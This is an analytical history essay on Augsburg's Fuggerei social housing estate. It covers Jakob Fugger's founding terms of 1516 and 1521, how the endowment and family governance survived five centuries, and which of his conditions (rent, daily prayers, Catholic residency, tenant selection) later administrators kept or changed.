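# The Fuggerei of Augsburg and its founder's intent

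## What Jakob Fugger founded in Augsburg, and on what terms

The Fuggerei is a walled housing estate in Augsburg, in southern Germany. *Die Fuggerei* (2024), a visitors' leaflet from the Fugger Foundations, lists 140 flats in 67 houses. About 150 people live there, all of them Catholic citizens of Augsburg in need. They pay 88 cents a year in rent, plus running costs, and promise to say three prayers a day for the founding family and other benefactors.

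The founder was Jakob Fugger (1459–1525), a merchant and banker known as "the Rich". Augsburg was then an imperial city, self-governing and with no lord but the emperor. Jakob learned his trade in Venice, ran the family firm with his elder brothers Ulrich and Georg, and made his fortune from silver, copper and loans to princes and popes. *フッガー家の公益活動と経営戦略* (吉森 [Yoshimori], 2012), a study of the family's charity and business strategy, puts the price of getting Charles V elected emperor in 1519 at 852,000 gulden, most of it bribes. Jakob financed about 544,000 of that. A gulden was a gold coin worth roughly a craftsman's weekly wage, so the loan, which makes his charitable gifts look rather small, equalled more than ten thousand years of one craftsman's work.

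### What a perpetual foundation was for

A foundation here means property that someone sets aside permanently for a fixed purpose and that other people run after the founder's death. The historian Benjamin Scheller explains in *Erfahrung, Erwartung und Erlösung* that permanence separates a foundation from an ordinary gift, because the property is kept and its income pays for the purpose again and again. Medieval founders had no theory of an immortal legal person that could hold the property, so they needed a group that kept replacing its own members, at first usually a monastery and later often a guild or a town council. A woman in fourteenth-century Lüneburg had her will entered in the town's register because, she explained, a council cannot die out.

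The belief in purgatory lay behind the wish for permanence. Catholics held that most souls, neither damned nor fully pure, went through a period of purification after death, and that the living could help them through it with masses, prayers and works of charity. Nobody could know how long this would take. It might last until the Last Judgement, so a founder had good reason to want prayers with no end date. Historians call the practice of paying for such remembrance *memoria*. Borgolte's *Stiftung und Memoria* argues that an exchange of gift and counter-gift sustained the practice, rather than any legal construction. The beneficiary received bread or housing and owed the founder prayers for as long as that support lasted.

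Founders' worries about the future were mostly about negligence. When the Augsburg citizen Siboto Stolzhirsch endowed bread and wine for the sick of a local hospital in 1283, he ordered that the money return to his heirs if the hospital failed to hand them out. According to Scheller, founders evidently did not consider that the purpose itself might become obsolete. They pictured the same acts repeating until the end of the world. He finds at least one exception, the merchant Francesco Datini of Prato, who in 1410 left his administrators wide freedom in how they helped the poor. An open-ended foundation was therefore conceivable a century before Jakob wrote his charter.

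### From the first plots to the deed

Jakob bought the first buildings and land for the estate, in a suburb of Augsburg, on 26 February 1514 and added more two years later. On 6 June 1516 he made a contract with the city. Dietmar Schiersner, a historian who directs the Fugger family's archive, describes its terms in *zur debatte* (2023). Jakob promised, for himself and his heirs, to pay the usual property tax on the purchase price of every plot, including any he bought later. Money the Fuggers spent on building and maintaining the dwellings would be tax-free, provided the residents paid no more than one Rhenish gulden a year in rent. The well-known rent was therefore a ceiling, recorded as a term of a tax agreement. The residents came under the city's authority like everyone else in Augsburg.

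Schiersner argues that the tax saving was too small to be the point, and the Fuggers in any case moved to a flat-rate tax for the very rich in 1520. Both sides gained certainty about whose law applied inside the estate. Jakob avoided the kind of dispute that an earlier Augsburg founder, Lorenz Egen, had with the parish of St. Moritz after setting up a chaplaincy on his own authority in 1410.

The contract also contains Jakob's first description of the people he meant to help, who were poor citizens and inhabitants of Augsburg, such as craftsmen and day labourers, who did not openly seek alms. Contemporaries thought of them as the shamefaced poor, people with work or a trade who were falling into poverty but would not beg. Jakob meant to pay part of their rent and house them more comfortably.

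Building began in 1516. In 1519, before the work was finished, Latin tablets went up over the three entrances in the names of Jakob and his brothers Georg and Ulrich, who had died in 1506 and 1510. The brothers declare on them that they were born for the good of their city, that they owe their wealth to God, and that they give 106 dwellings to "their diligent but indigent fellow citizens", as the Fugger Foundations' *The Foundation's mission* translates the Latin. In 1523 there were 52 houses, which at two dwellings each makes 104. The figure of 106 was probably the planned number, since the tablets went up before the last houses were built.

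Jakob Fugger's deed of 23 August 1521 covers three foundations: the Fuggerei, the family's burial chapel in the church of St. Anna, and a preaching post at St. Moritz, Jakob's parish church. All three predate the deed. The preaching post dates from 1517, and the chapel was consecrated in 1518.

This drawn-out beginning is why reference works disagree about the founding date. Counting from the purchase of land gives 1514, and counting from the contract or the start of building gives 1516. *World's Oldest Charity*, a newspaper article of 1934, gives 1519, the year of the tablets. *The Princely Fuggerei in Augsburg*, an entry for an old drawing in German History in Documents and Images, gives two dates, "endowed" in 1521 and "built in 1519". Augsburg celebrates the anniversary of the deed, which is the right date for the legal foundation. Jakob's intentions were formed earlier, since he had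 fixed the rent and the kind of tenant five years before the deed.

### The terms of 1521

In the deed, Jakob briefly describes the residents as pious poor people and says the places should go to those on whom the help would be best spent. He did not explain the second condition, but Schiersner thinks he meant households with a fair prospect of escaping poverty for good and saving some money, which would make it a merchant's criterion as much as a charitable one. Schiersner finds the same thinking in the syphilis treatment house that the Fuggers ran on the estate from its first years, which took only patients who seemed curable. Need, family circumstances, age, health and occupation all counted in choosing residents, and the deed covers some of these explicitly. Beggars were excluded. The deed sets no confessional test, and Jakob's nephew Anton did not add one when he renewed it in 1548.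 The restriction to Catholics developed later, in practice.

Everyone in the estate who was capable of it, young or old, had to say one Our Father, one Hail Mary and one Creed each day, which took a couple of minutes. The prayers were meant to help and comfort the souls of Jakob, his parents, his siblings and the family's descendants. Each household had to commit in writing to saying them.

Under the deed, the three foundations were to last "hinfüro in ewig Zeit", from now on for all time, as quoted in Neues Ruhrwort's *Vorbild hochherziger Freigibigkeit* (2021). For the Fuggerei, this brought a duty to maintain the buildings and develop the estate further, as the Library of Congress' *500-Year Anniversary of the Fuggerei* (2021) notes. A later administrator who added houses would therefore be following Jakob's instructions. The Fugger Foundations' *Jakob Fugger* also credits him with "flexibility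 clauses" that let his successors adapt to new political and economic conditions. That may well be right, but it is the foundation's own account of its founder and does not quote the clauses.

The clearest evidence of how the Fuggerei was to be governed is the signatures on the deed. Jakob was married but childless, and his nephews Raymund and Hieronymus signed with him, so the next generation was party to the deed from the start. The Foundations regard it as binding on every generation since. Schiersner and Neues Ruhrwort show that Jakob left the work to his own family, under the law of a city with which he had already settled his differences. Neither reports that he named a governing council like the one that runs the estate today.

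Sources disagree about the sums. Neues Ruhrwort gives the capital in the deed as 15,000 gulden for the burial chapel, 10,000 for the Fuggerei and 1,000 for the preaching post. On those figures, the chapel received more than the housing for the poor. But *Mäzene und Stifter*, an article in the history magazine *Damals*, gives the same 15,000 gulden as the cost of the chapel's sumptuous furnishings, about 250 to 300 years of a craftsman's pay. Yoshimori, who relies heavily on popular biographies, puts the cost of building the Fuggerei at no more than 25,000 gulden by adding 15,000 to a fund of 10,000.

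These readings cannot all be correct. The 15,000 gulden seems most likely to be the cost of the chapel, which was already finished in 1521. The Fugger Foundations' *Motivations for the foundations* describes an endowment of 10,000 florins (the same coin), held in an account with the family firm, which brought in 500 a year for the foundations. It mentions no second fund. At the same 5 per cent, a further 15,000 would have yielded 750 gulden a year for a single chapel in a friary church, 50 per cent more than the income from the 10,000. It is therefore fairly safe to treat the 10,000 as working capital. Whatever the 15,000 was for, the endowment of the Fuggerei was under 2 per cent of what Jakob advanced for one imperial election.

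### What Jakob wanted from it

The Fuggerei gave poor residents housing, and in return they prayed every day for the souls of the Fugger family. In the contract of 1516, which concerns only the housing, Jakob gave as his reasons the praise of God, the honour of the Virgin Mary and the heavenly host, and the furthering of his own soul's eternal joy. The Fugger Foundations therefore separate his motives too neatly when they assign one to each foundation: the Fuggerei for his fellow citizens, the preaching post for the faith, and the chapel for the salvation of the family.

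In the preamble of 1521, Jakob dropped the reference to his soul and instead thanked God for his success in trade, which leaves some doubt about how much he cared about his soul's salvation. Schiersner does not take this as a change of heart, since the prayers later in the deed make no sense without purgatory. Jakob's first will, also from 1521, supports this reading. In it he hoped for his soul's release from the "dungeon" of purgatory, an expression that Scheller, who has read a great many such documents, finds quite extraordinary. Most founders of the time used only a formula about the salvation of the soul.

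The Damals article treats honour as Jakob's main motive and the Fuggerei as an investment in reputation. The Fuggers were newcomers who had been in Augsburg only since 1367 and did not enter its patrician class until 1538. They were also hated. In 1520 Martin Luther wanted the authorities to put a bridle in the mouths of the Fuggers and firms like them, and he asked how one man could lawfully pile up such royal wealth. Luther's attack can't explain why Jakob built the Fuggerei, because the land purchases, the contract and the tablets all precede it. But the article says that resentment of the family was older than Luther's pamphlet, and Jakob may well have been answering that resentment by building homes for honest workers.

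They also state an aim unrelated to his soul. According to the Latin, the brothers gave as an example of outstanding generosity, and Schiersner takes this to mean that they wanted other rich citizens to copy them. A few did something similar. In 1558 the Protestant Susanne Neidhart, possibly with the Fuggerei in mind, left three houses with room for 13 flats, to be let to the needy at a modest rent. Two Catholic citizens set up small funds for rent subsidies in 1561 and 1570. These were minor foundations among the many in Augsburg at the time.

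### The older model: Egen's almshouse

A comparison with an older almshouse, known as the Antonspfründe after its patron St. Anthony, best shows how unusual Jakob's arrangement was. Lorenz Egen, then the richest man in Augsburg, founded it in 1410, in his own words, for the eternal happiness and salvation of the souls of his forebears and descendants. It took in twelve old and frail men who could no longer work and met all their needs, with a room each, clothing, meals at a common table, and servants to nurse them when necessary.

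In return they prayed for most of the day. Under the rules that Egen's son Peter wrote down in 1445, the men, all dressed in black like monks, gathered at the founder's tomb after getting up and said 15 Our Fathers and 15 Hail Marys. They then attended Mass in the house chapel and another with the Dominicans next door, and went back to the Dominicans for the evening services. They said three of each prayer before both meals and 15 of each at the tomb before bed. On the founders' anniversaries they added 50 of each. On an ordinary day each man said 72 prayers, which made 864 for the house, not counting the services. If two adults in each of the 106 promised dwellings of the Fuggerei kept to their duty, they would say 636 prayers a day.

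So Jakob was paying much more for fewer prayers, but Schiersner does not think this made the Fuggerei a mainly secular project with some piety added. In his reading, Jakob regarded honest work as a form of worship too, an idea he shared with late medieval mysticism, and wanted tenants who had time for it. They got only cheap housing, without food, clothing or care. Paying even a token rent reminded them that they were tenants with obligations, not recipients of alms.

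The layout follows from this. Comparable estates in Flanders and Venice had central squares where neighbours could meet, and churches or chapels where they could pray together. The Fuggerei had no square or front gardens, and nobody planned a chapel there until 1580. Its gates shut at fixed hours to keep people from roaming the city at night. Schiersner finds it surprising that historians have not properly examined whether the design worked, in the sense that families earned their way out.

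Egen's house kept to its original purpose for about 130 years, into the 1540s. Schiersner does not report whether it then closed or was put to another use, and he gives no cause for the change. The Reformation is an obvious possible cause. All the reformers rejected the idea that prayers could help the dead, and Catholic worship was possible again in Augsburg only from the summer of 1547. Unlike the tenants of the Fuggerei, who had their own work, Egen's twelve men spent their whole day on masses and prayers at a tomb, so they could no longer do the job as he had conceived it.

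## How the money, the governance and the buildings survived

### From a saint's account to woodland

Jakob put the endowment of 10,000 gulden into an account in the Fugger firm under the name of St. Ulrich, the patron saint of Augsburg. The firm used the money in its own business and owed the foundations 5 per cent interest a year. According to the Fugger Foundations, this made the saint a partner in the firm, and the Fuggers hoped for his blessing on its trade. Italian merchants had done the same before them, and many other German donor families did too. Five per cent was the highest interest rate the Church allowed, so a pious founder could accept it in good conscience.

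The charity had become a creditor of a bank that lent to monarchs. In 1546, when the firm's assets peaked, its debtors included the emperor Charles V, Henry VIII of England and the kings of Portugal and Denmark, according to the Fugger Foundations' *History of the Fugger family since 1367*. If a crown stopped paying, the firm might be unable to pay the interest it owed the charity, and the Fuggerei would have had little income except the tenants' rents. The Fugger Foundations concede in *Brief history of the Fuggerei* that the endowment was at risk for as long as it stayed in the firm. Its managers later placed part of it with other companies and lent part to several smaller borrowers. This helped protect the endowment if any one debtor failed, but not if a war ruined many of them at once or money lost its value.

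In 1660 the managers put everything into landed estates, though they seem to have been retreating from other investments more than following a plan. The Fugger Foundations write that the move proved wise only later. The case for land was not new. Jakob's nephew and successor Anton had bought large estates in Swabia for the family a century earlier, because big loans had become less secure and the mines were bringing in less. The firm was also giving up trade at about this time, so the endowment would have had to be reinvested anyway. Some of it may already have gone, since the Foundations' *A sustainable basis for the foundations* describes the step as a conversion of the "remaining" assets. Mike Esterl reported in the *Wall Street Journal* in 2008 that the family came to prefer forests after losing money on investments with higher yields.

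Forestry was probably not the estates' main source of income from the start. The Fugger Foundations' publications date the change differently. *Adventsstimmung in der Fuggerei* (2025) gives 1660, *Economic basis* gives the end of the 18th century, and *Quick guide* gives the "late 1800s". The end of the 18th century fits best with what else the Foundations report. They have employed trained foresters since 1820, and their purchases since 1848 have enlarged the forest from 1,450 hectares to 3,200.

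Land mattered most in the 20th century, when the hyperinflation of 1923 and the currency reform of 1948 destroyed German savings held as money. The rent of one gulden is now 88 cents. Converted at the same rate, the 10,000 gulden in the St. Ulrich account would now be €8,800 and earn €440 a year in interest. A forest has no face value for inflation to erode, and its owner can sell the timber at current prices in any new currency.

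This safety comes with low returns. Esterl's article is also the source of the often repeated figure for the trust's return, 0.5 to 2 per cent a year after inflation. One newspaper's range can't represent five centuries of returns. But if it is roughly right, the foundations need assets worth 50 to 200 times their annual spending to keep those assets from shrinking. At Jakob's 5 per cent, 20 times was enough, provided the debtors paid and money kept its value.

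Timber income is also less steady than the Foundations sometimes suggest. The Fugger Foundations' *The Fuggerei*, a leaflet for visitors, describes forestry revenue as "fluctuating heavily", although the Foundations also credit forestry with good, stable earnings over the last 200 years. Severe storms in 1990 and 1999 flattened shallow-rooted spruce, and bark beetles have attacked it in dry summers since. The foresters have therefore been planting a more mixed forest, with hardier trees such as Douglas fir. In the Fugger Foundations' *Generationenwechsel im Stiftungsforstamt* (2021), the new head forester expects today's planting to be harvested in 100 years, and the chair of the family council notes that income from trees dating from the Weimar Republic is supporting today's residents.

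Forestry now brings in 70 per cent of the income, entrance fees 20 per cent and property outside the Fuggerei 10 per cent. The Library of Congress gave the same shares in 2021, so they are at least five years old. They come without totals, but *Günstig wohnen* (Vogler 2021) puts the number of visitors at well over 200,000 a year. If visitors paid €6 each on average, entrance fees would bring in €1.2 million and the whole income would be about €6 million, though this estimate gives an order of magnitude at best.

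### Why the rent could stay at one gulden

Jakob planned 106 dwellings at no more than one gulden each, so rent could bring in at most 106 gulden a year, compared with 500 from the St. Ulrich account. The rent helped, but the estate never depended on it, so it could stay the same while prices rose.

Today the 140 flats, at 88 cents a year each, bring in €123.20 a year in rent, less than the price of sixteen adult visitor tickets at €8. Renovating a single flat costs around €60,000, according to the Fugger Foundations' *Fuggerei Förderstiftung*, or about 487 years of rent from the entire estate. Tenants also pay their running costs, which Vogler puts at €85 a month, more than a thousand times the rent over a year.

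Inflation is only part of the explanation. If the rent had stayed at a craftsman's weekly wage and now stood at €700 a year, the 140 flats would bring in €98,000 a year, which would not cover the renovation of two of them. The foundations would gain little from the increase, but poor tenants would notice it.

The Fuggerei is short of money for upkeep. About ten flats fall vacant each year, and if all of them needed a full renovation, the work would cost €600,000. In November 2025 the Fugger Foundations appealed for donations towards urgent renovations, so that empty flats could go to new residents sooner. A local savings bank offered to double the gifts, up to €20,000 in all, which is a third of the cost of fully renovating one flat.

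### Family control and paid managers

Jakob died in 1525, and Anton, his named sole successor, took over the firm at the age of 32. For the next 35 years, Anton ran the business that held the endowment and looked after the charity it funded. According to the Fugger Foundations' *Anton Fugger*, he completed the estate, maintained it and put surpluses from trade into the foundations. The arrangement worked well, but it made the charity depend a good deal on one relative's ability and goodwill.

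The Fuggerei's survival also depended on Anton Fugger's politics. In 1546 Augsburg joined the Schmalkaldic War on the side of an alliance of Protestant princes and cities against Emperor Charles V. Anton, a Catholic and the emperor's banker, moved the firm's headquarters to Schwaz. Augsburg was on the losing side, and in 1547 Anton negotiated for the city, knelt before the emperor in Ulm and helped with the payments Charles demanded.

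A year later, on 31 July 1548, Anton renewed Jakob's deed and reorganised all the foundations, with "administrators" as their highest authority. The timing suggests that the war prompted this, but that is a guess. The administrators' office developed into the Seniorat, the council in which the heads of the surviving Fugger lines now govern the foundations. In the same year Anton endowed the syphilis treatment house on the estate as a separate foundation, along with an infirmary at Waltenhausen for 50 needy people. The infirmary was the only Fugger foundation that could help family members who had fallen into poverty. One administration now manages nine Fugger Foundations, including the Fuggerei.

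Anton's will required the firm to stop trading six years after his death, which meant 1566. His heirs ignored this and carried on for nearly a century. If they had obeyed, any endowment money still in the firm would have had to leave it about 90 years before the move into land.

The family kept Jakob's charter but disregarded Anton's will, so loyalty to an ancestor can't explain both. Self-interest probably explains much of the difference. The firm was the heirs' own business, and nobody outside the family had much reason to make them close it. The foundations, by contrast, had their own assets, which the family could use only for the foundations' purposes. They also had tenants, and a contract with the city backed the estate.

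The Seniorat today consists of representatives of three lines, Fugger-Babenhausen, Fugger-Kirchberg and Fugger-Glött. It acts as the board and appoints a professional administrator, who traditionally lives on the estate. A 1548 decree by Anton limited succession to male descendants. If that rule ever applied to the council, it no longer does, since Maria Elisabeth Gräfin Thun-Fugger chaired it in 2021. Having three lines is a sensible precaution, because the council could continue if one died out.

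The foundations' managers tend to stay for a long time. Wolf-Dietrich Graf von Hundt became administrator in 1998 and announced in the Fugger Foundations' *Bevorstehender Wechsel in der Leitung der Fuggerschen Stiftungen* (2024) that he would leave at the end of 2024. As administrator, he introduced the museums, built up the tourist business and brought wind power into the forests. Daniel Hobohm held the post by November 2025. The head forester who retired in 2021 had served for more than 30 years.

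### War, annexation and bombing

Schiersner, in the Katholische Akademie in Bayern's *Ecumenical success and social commitment*, attributes the Fuggerei's survival partly to lucky coincidences and partly to its institutional form, which let its managers adapt their practice as society changed. The relative importance of the two varied from crisis to crisis.

During the Thirty Years' War (1618–1648), Augsburg lost more than half its residents to fighting, plague and hunger. In 1642 two buildings in the Fuggerei, which had begun with 52 houses, were total losses and another 28 were only partly habitable. The residents did most of the repair work themselves. Jakob's design helped, since he had wanted craftsmen and day labourers as tenants. The twelve infirm men in Lorenz Egen's almshouse could not have done this work. The Fuggerei's infirmary and syphilis house, which had closed around 1630,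 never reopened as hospitals.

In 1806 Augsburg lost its status as a free imperial city and, like the Fuggers' own estates, became part of the kingdom of Bavaria. This threatened the Fuggerei's legal position, which Jakob had settled in a contract with the self-governing city. The foundations could have lost their independent administration, and the family its control over how to spend the income. According to the Fugger Foundations, "skilful negotiation" saved that independence. This suggests capable custodians, but it is the family institution's own judgment, and the Foundations do not name the negotiators or describe any concessions they made. Some of the estate's work did pass to public bodies. Its schools, which had taught children from the Fuggerei and the surrounding suburb since 1592, closed in 1809, when two public schools opened nearby.

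Under the Nazis, the foundations again risked losing their independent administration. The Foundations do not explain what prevented this. Skill may have, but so may the end of the regime after only twelve years, which there is no good reason to attribute to the founder or the family.

The estate's survival did not protect everyone who had lived there. Aloisia Kempter, who had a mental disability, lived in the Fuggerei until 1934, when her father placed her in a municipal asylum because her mother had died and he could no longer look after her. In 1941 the Nazis deported her to Hartheim Castle and murdered her there under "Aktion T4", their programme for killing disabled people.

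The worst physical damage came on the night of 25–26 February 1944, when the Royal Air Force bombed Augsburg. The Fugger Foundations' short history puts the destruction at "over half" of the buildings, their *Fuggerei erinnert an Bombennacht von Augsburg* (2024) at two thirds, and Smithsonian Magazine's *After almost 500 years German utopia is still going strong* at about 75 per cent. The Seniorat had built a bunker on the estate the year before, and 200 residents survived the raid in it. On 1 March, while the war was still going on, the Seniorat's members resolved to start rebuilding at once.

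The people in charge were responsible for the bunker and the quick decision, but the move of 1660 helped pay for the rebuilding in a way nobody could have foreseen. The foundations' wealth was in forests outside the city, so the raid that wrecked the houses left their main source of income intact. The Fugger Foundations state that they have always built and maintained the Fuggerei without public subsidy. That is true only if one leaves out the tax exemption of 1516, but the statement does suggest that they paid for the rebuilding themselves.

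After the war the Foundations also enlarged the estate, as earlier generations had done. In 1879 Prince Leopold Fugger-Babenhausen had bought a plot with foundation money, and twelve more houses were built on it. This time the Foundations added two buildings for widows, according to their *Life in a 500 year old tradition*. Land purchases between the 1950s and 1971 made the estate a third larger and brought it to its present size. If the bombs destroyed two thirds of the old estate, only about a quarter of what visitors see today dates from before 1944. The rest is reconstruction or post-war extension, some of it built with pieces that the Foundations salvaged from other ruined houses in Augsburg.

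## Which founding terms were kept and which changed

Jakob's terms still applied to the rebuilt houses. How faithful his successors have been depends on whether they owe it to him to follow the letter of what he wrote, serve his purpose in writing it, or do what he would want if he could see Augsburg today. A rule can be followed exactly and no longer serve its purpose, and a guess about what he would want today can contradict both the rule and its purpose.

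| | In Jakob's time | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Rent | At most one gulden a year, about a week's wages | 88 cents a year, plus running costs |
| Prayers | Three a day, with a written promise | Three a day, as a term of the rental agreement |
| Religion | No condition in the documents | Catholics only |
| Tie to the city | Citizens and inhabitants of Augsburg | At least two years' residence |
| Households | Mostly families, many working at home | Mostly people living alone |
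| Shared space | No square and no church | A church, a small square and a beer garden |
| Burial chapel | Family tomb in a friary church | No new burials; a Catholic chapel in a Protestant church |
| Preaching post | The Fuggers propose the preacher | The Fuggers propose the preacher |

### Rent and prayers

Smithsonian Magazine puts the original rent at about a month's pay for a labourer, which is less plausible than a week's wages for a craftsman. If 15,000 gulden was 250 to 300 years of a craftsman's pay, as the Damals article says, then a craftsman earned 50 to 60 gulden a year, and the rent of one gulden was roughly a week's wages. A labourer earned less, but probably not as little as a quarter of that.

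The rent once took about 2 per cent of a craftsman's income. At €14 an hour, close to the German minimum wage, a tenant now earns it in under four minutes. Inflation reduced the rent's real value without any breach of the 1516 contract, which set only a maximum.

Some founders did allow for changing sums. Scheller cites an Augsburg woman who in 1469 left money to hospital patients, with each payment to be two to four pence, depending on what the capital earned. But she was guarding against a poor yield. A founder who expected the same acts to repeat until the Last Judgement had little reason to expect the coin to lose almost all its value.

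Schiersner thinks Jakob charged rent partly to remind tenants that they were not living on alms. Today's rent of 88 cents a year is hardly enough to do that, but the running costs may be. At €85 a month they come to €1,020 a year, or about a week and a half's pay for someone earning €700 a week. A tenant's total yearly bill is therefore fairly close to what Jakob had in mind, although his tenants presumably had to buy their own firewood as well. The gates close at 10 pm, and according to the Fugger Foundations, residents who come home later pay the night watchman 50 cents, or a euro (more than a year's rent) after midnight.

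The prayers have changed less. Jakob wanted a written promise from each household, and the duty to pray is now part of the rental agreement, as Rollenhagen (2022) reports in *Germany's Fuggerei is world's oldest social housing project*. She notes that it is hard to check whether residents say the prayers. It was always hard, because Jakob's tenants could pray at home or while they worked, unlike Egen's twelve men, who prayed together at a tomb where anyone could count them.

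Scheller reports that 114 of 541 wills registered by a London court in the 15th century arranged for somebody else to take over the income and find replacements if the people paid to pray neglected their prayers. Schiersner mentions no such penalty in Jakob's deed, only the promise to pray, so the lack of checks today does not depart from the terms of 1521. If all 150 residents keep their word, Jakob gets 450 prayers a day, compared with the 636 he could have expected from two adults in each of the planned dwellings.

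The Foundations also commemorate Jakob with a framed portrait, which each tenant receives on moving in, according to Thiede (2025) in *Der Mann mit der Goldhaube*. One subject of a 2025 exhibition on the estate was what tenants have done with their portraits.

### How the Fuggerei became Catholic

Jakob's documents do not require residents to be Catholic, and neither does Anton's renewal of 1548. In 1516 there could not have been such a rule, because there were no Protestants yet. The Fugger Foundations nevertheless present the rule as Jakob's own, part of an "exact definition" he gave of who could live there, and Vogler reports that the conditions of admission have not changed since the founding.

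In his essay for the Katholische Akademie in Bayern, Schiersner traces the rule admitting only Catholics to the prayers required of tenants. All of Augsburg had once prayed for the dead, but after the Reformation the practice became a mark of Catholicism. A Lutheran tenant would have had to promise daily prayers for souls in purgatory, which Lutheran preachers said did not exist. Schiersner assumes that the Fugger family was pragmatic about admission until the second half of the 16th century, when Augsburg was adjusting to having two confessions.

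The building history fits that date. The Fugger Foundations record that the Fuggers added the church of St. Markus only in 1581–82. The schools came later, including one from the mid-17th century meant to teach children Catholic doctrine. The family also gave decisive support to a Jesuit college in the city. This was not unusual for Augsburg, where, according to Schiersner, founders rarely provided explicitly for both confessions.

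Jakob's terms arguably implied the Catholics-only rule all along. He wanted effective prayers from people who believed in them, and after the Reformation only Catholics did. The best evidence against this is Anton's 1548 renewal, which included no religious test. By then Augsburg had been through a religious war and a period without Catholic worship, and Anton had been on the Catholic side throughout. If he thought his uncle's foundation needed a religious test, this was the time to add one. He may have thought it too obvious to mention or too provocative in a largely Protestant city, or he may have been content to house any poor neighbour who would say the prayers.

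The rule that residents must belong to the Church looks like a reasonable inference that later Fuggers drew from the prayers. Jakob never wrote it down, and the Foundations should not credit it to him. They also apply it rather oddly. Rollenhagen reports that Doris Herzog, a social worker on the estate, asks the parish office whether an applicant is a member. The Foundations do not check whether residents say the prayers, which Jakob did require in writing.

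The requirement that residents be Catholic excludes far more people now than it would have in 1516, when nearly every poor craftsman in Augsburg was Catholic. Today the estate turns away Protestants, Muslims and people of no religion, however poor they are and however willing to pray. The required tie to the city, by contrast, has loosened, and two years' residence is now enough, according to Thiede.

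### Who lives there now

The first residents were mostly families. The Fugger Foundations report that sack carriers and candlemakers had workshops on the estate, and that other residents traded or ran small businesses from home. According to the Foundations' visitors' leaflet, some used the attics as workshops, and the yards had sheds for small livestock. If an average household had four members, the 104 dwellings of 1523 held more than 400 people.

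About 150 people now live in the 140 flats, so most must live alone, even if ten flats are empty for renovation. Most flats measure about 60 square metres, so the typical resident has a home to themselves that Jakob meant for a family.

Many residents are old. Noel Guobadia, who came as a teenager with his mother and brother, told Rollenhagen that most residents at the time were elderly. Ilona Barber moved in at about 65, after struggling on a small pension. Part of Herzog's job is to deal with health insurers and medical services so that residents can stay in their homes. This useful work is closer to what Egen's servants did for his twelve old men than to anything Jakob planned.

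The Fugger Foundations maintain that the aim is still to help people back onto their own feet, but the turnover figures only weakly support this claim. According to Vogler, residents stay for 14 years on average, some stay for 30, and about ten flats fall vacant each year. The average stay and the vacancy rate are consistent, since 140 flats divided by ten vacancies a year gives 14 years. The figures don't show why people leave, but someone who moves in at 65 and stays for the average time leaves at 79, probably for reasons other than a higher income.

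Fourteen years is only an average, though. If some tenants stay for 30 years, others must leave well before 14, and some of those may have become able to support themselves. Guobadia is the best case for the Foundations' view. The low rent let him live on a trainee's pay without fear of losing his home, and at 20 he took a flat of his own. But that flat was also in the Fuggerei, and he was still there at 27. Settling the question would require figures on how many tenants leave for ordinary flats and how many move to care homes or die.

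There is also no good historical record to compare this with. Sczesny (2006), in *bitte ich um die milde Gabe und den Genuß der Aufnahme*, studies petitions from needy people in 19th-century Augsburg. The title quotes an applicant begging for the "charitable gift" of admission to the Fuggerei. This is the language of alms, which Jakob had tried to keep out of the Fuggerei, though petitioners had every reason to sound humble.

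The criteria for choosing tenants have also changed. Age and family circumstances once counted in judging an applicant's prospects, but the Fugger Foundations now state that neither is decisive. This is fairer to pensioners, but it removes Jakob's way of picking people who were likely to move on. His belief in work survives mainly in the small jobs that able residents do for the estate, as gardeners, sextons or night watchmen.

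Jakob's layout discouraged idling, but Guobadia says today's shared spaces and evenings in the beer garden have made him feel at home among his older neighbours. People who live alone and no longer work probably benefit more from company than from a layout that keeps them at their trade.

The visitors are harder to reconcile with the original purpose. Thiede reports about 220,000 a year, which is some 600 a day, or nearly 1,500 a year for every resident. Jakob was housing people too ashamed to ask openly for alms. Astrid Gabler, the Foundations' spokeswoman, told Rollenhagen that he gave people who had slipped into poverty a right to privacy. Tenants still have some privacy behind their own front doors, but when they step outside on a summer afternoon, visitors can see that they receive charity. The brothers did want the public to notice their generosity, and the visitors help to pay for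 it. Even so, the loss of privacy is a real burden on the tenants, and Jakob can hardly have foreseen it when he made the deed in 1521.

### The chapel and the preaching post

The housing estate, called the Fuggerei since 1531, is one of three foundations in Jakob's deed. In *Memoria an der Zeitenwende*, Scheller follows all three from about 1505 to 1555 to study how foundations and historical change affect each other. Their fortunes diverged during those fifty years.

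Jakob spent the most on the chapel, at 15,000 gulden. The Fugger Foundations' *The Fugger Chapel at St. Anna* describes this sum as an endowment, but it may have been the cost of building the chapel. In 1509 he and his brother Ulrich agreed with the Carmelite friars of St. Anna on a tomb for the men of the family. The chapel was meant to help their souls, and it also advertised the firm's creditworthiness.

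St. Anna then became the centre of the Reformation in Augsburg, and its prior, Johannes Frosch, sided with Luther. The first Protestant communion service in the church took place on 25 December 1525, according to bavarikon's *Die Evangelisch-Lutherische Kirchengemeinde Sankt Anna Augsburg*. Jakob died five days later, yet his tomb is in the chapel. The monastery was dissolved in 1534, according to bavarikon's *Museum Lutherstiege*.

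After that, St. Anna had no friars to pray at the tombs. Jakob's nephews Raymund and Hieronymus were the only members of the next generation buried there with the three brothers. The family buried later members in Augsburg's remaining Catholic churches and on its country estates. It may well have paid for masses there too, but the Fugger Foundations do not report that anyone took over the friars' prayers for Jakob.

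Thiede notes that the chapel is still Catholic, inside a church that has long been Protestant. The building has lasted very well, and the Foundations call it the first religious Renaissance structure in Germany. But as a family tomb with a religious community around it, the chapel failed only thirteen years after a deed meant to last forever.

Jakob had no obvious reason to expect the tenants' prayers to outlast the Carmelites'. According to Scheller, only religious communities were stable enough in the early and high Middle Ages to look after a foundation permanently, and the Carmelites must have seemed better guardians of a prayer than the tenants. But the family could always find another tenant who was willing to pray, while it could not replace a friary in a city that no longer wanted friars.

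The preaching post cost much less, and its founding terms have survived better. The parishioners of St. Moritz wanted better sermons, and Jakob took up their cause. He won the right to propose candidates for preacher and parish priest, and gave 1,000 florins, which yielded 50 a year towards the priest's keep, according to the Fugger Foundations' *St. Moritz*. The endowment is still independent, the Seniorat still exercises its right of appointment, and the family has a box in the church. It is unclear whether the arrangement still gets the parish a better preacher than it would otherwise have.

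### What Jakob would want now

The Fuggerei has an excellent record of following the letter of the deed, and the preaching post has a good one. Jakob's purpose has been fulfilled less consistently. Needy people in Augsburg still get cheap housing, on more generous terms than he set, but there is little evidence that many of them earn enough to leave, and the friars no longer pray for his soul. The Foundations go further, saying they have carefully observed the donors' wishes and "applied [them] to contemporary conditions", which amounts to a claim about what Jakob would want today.

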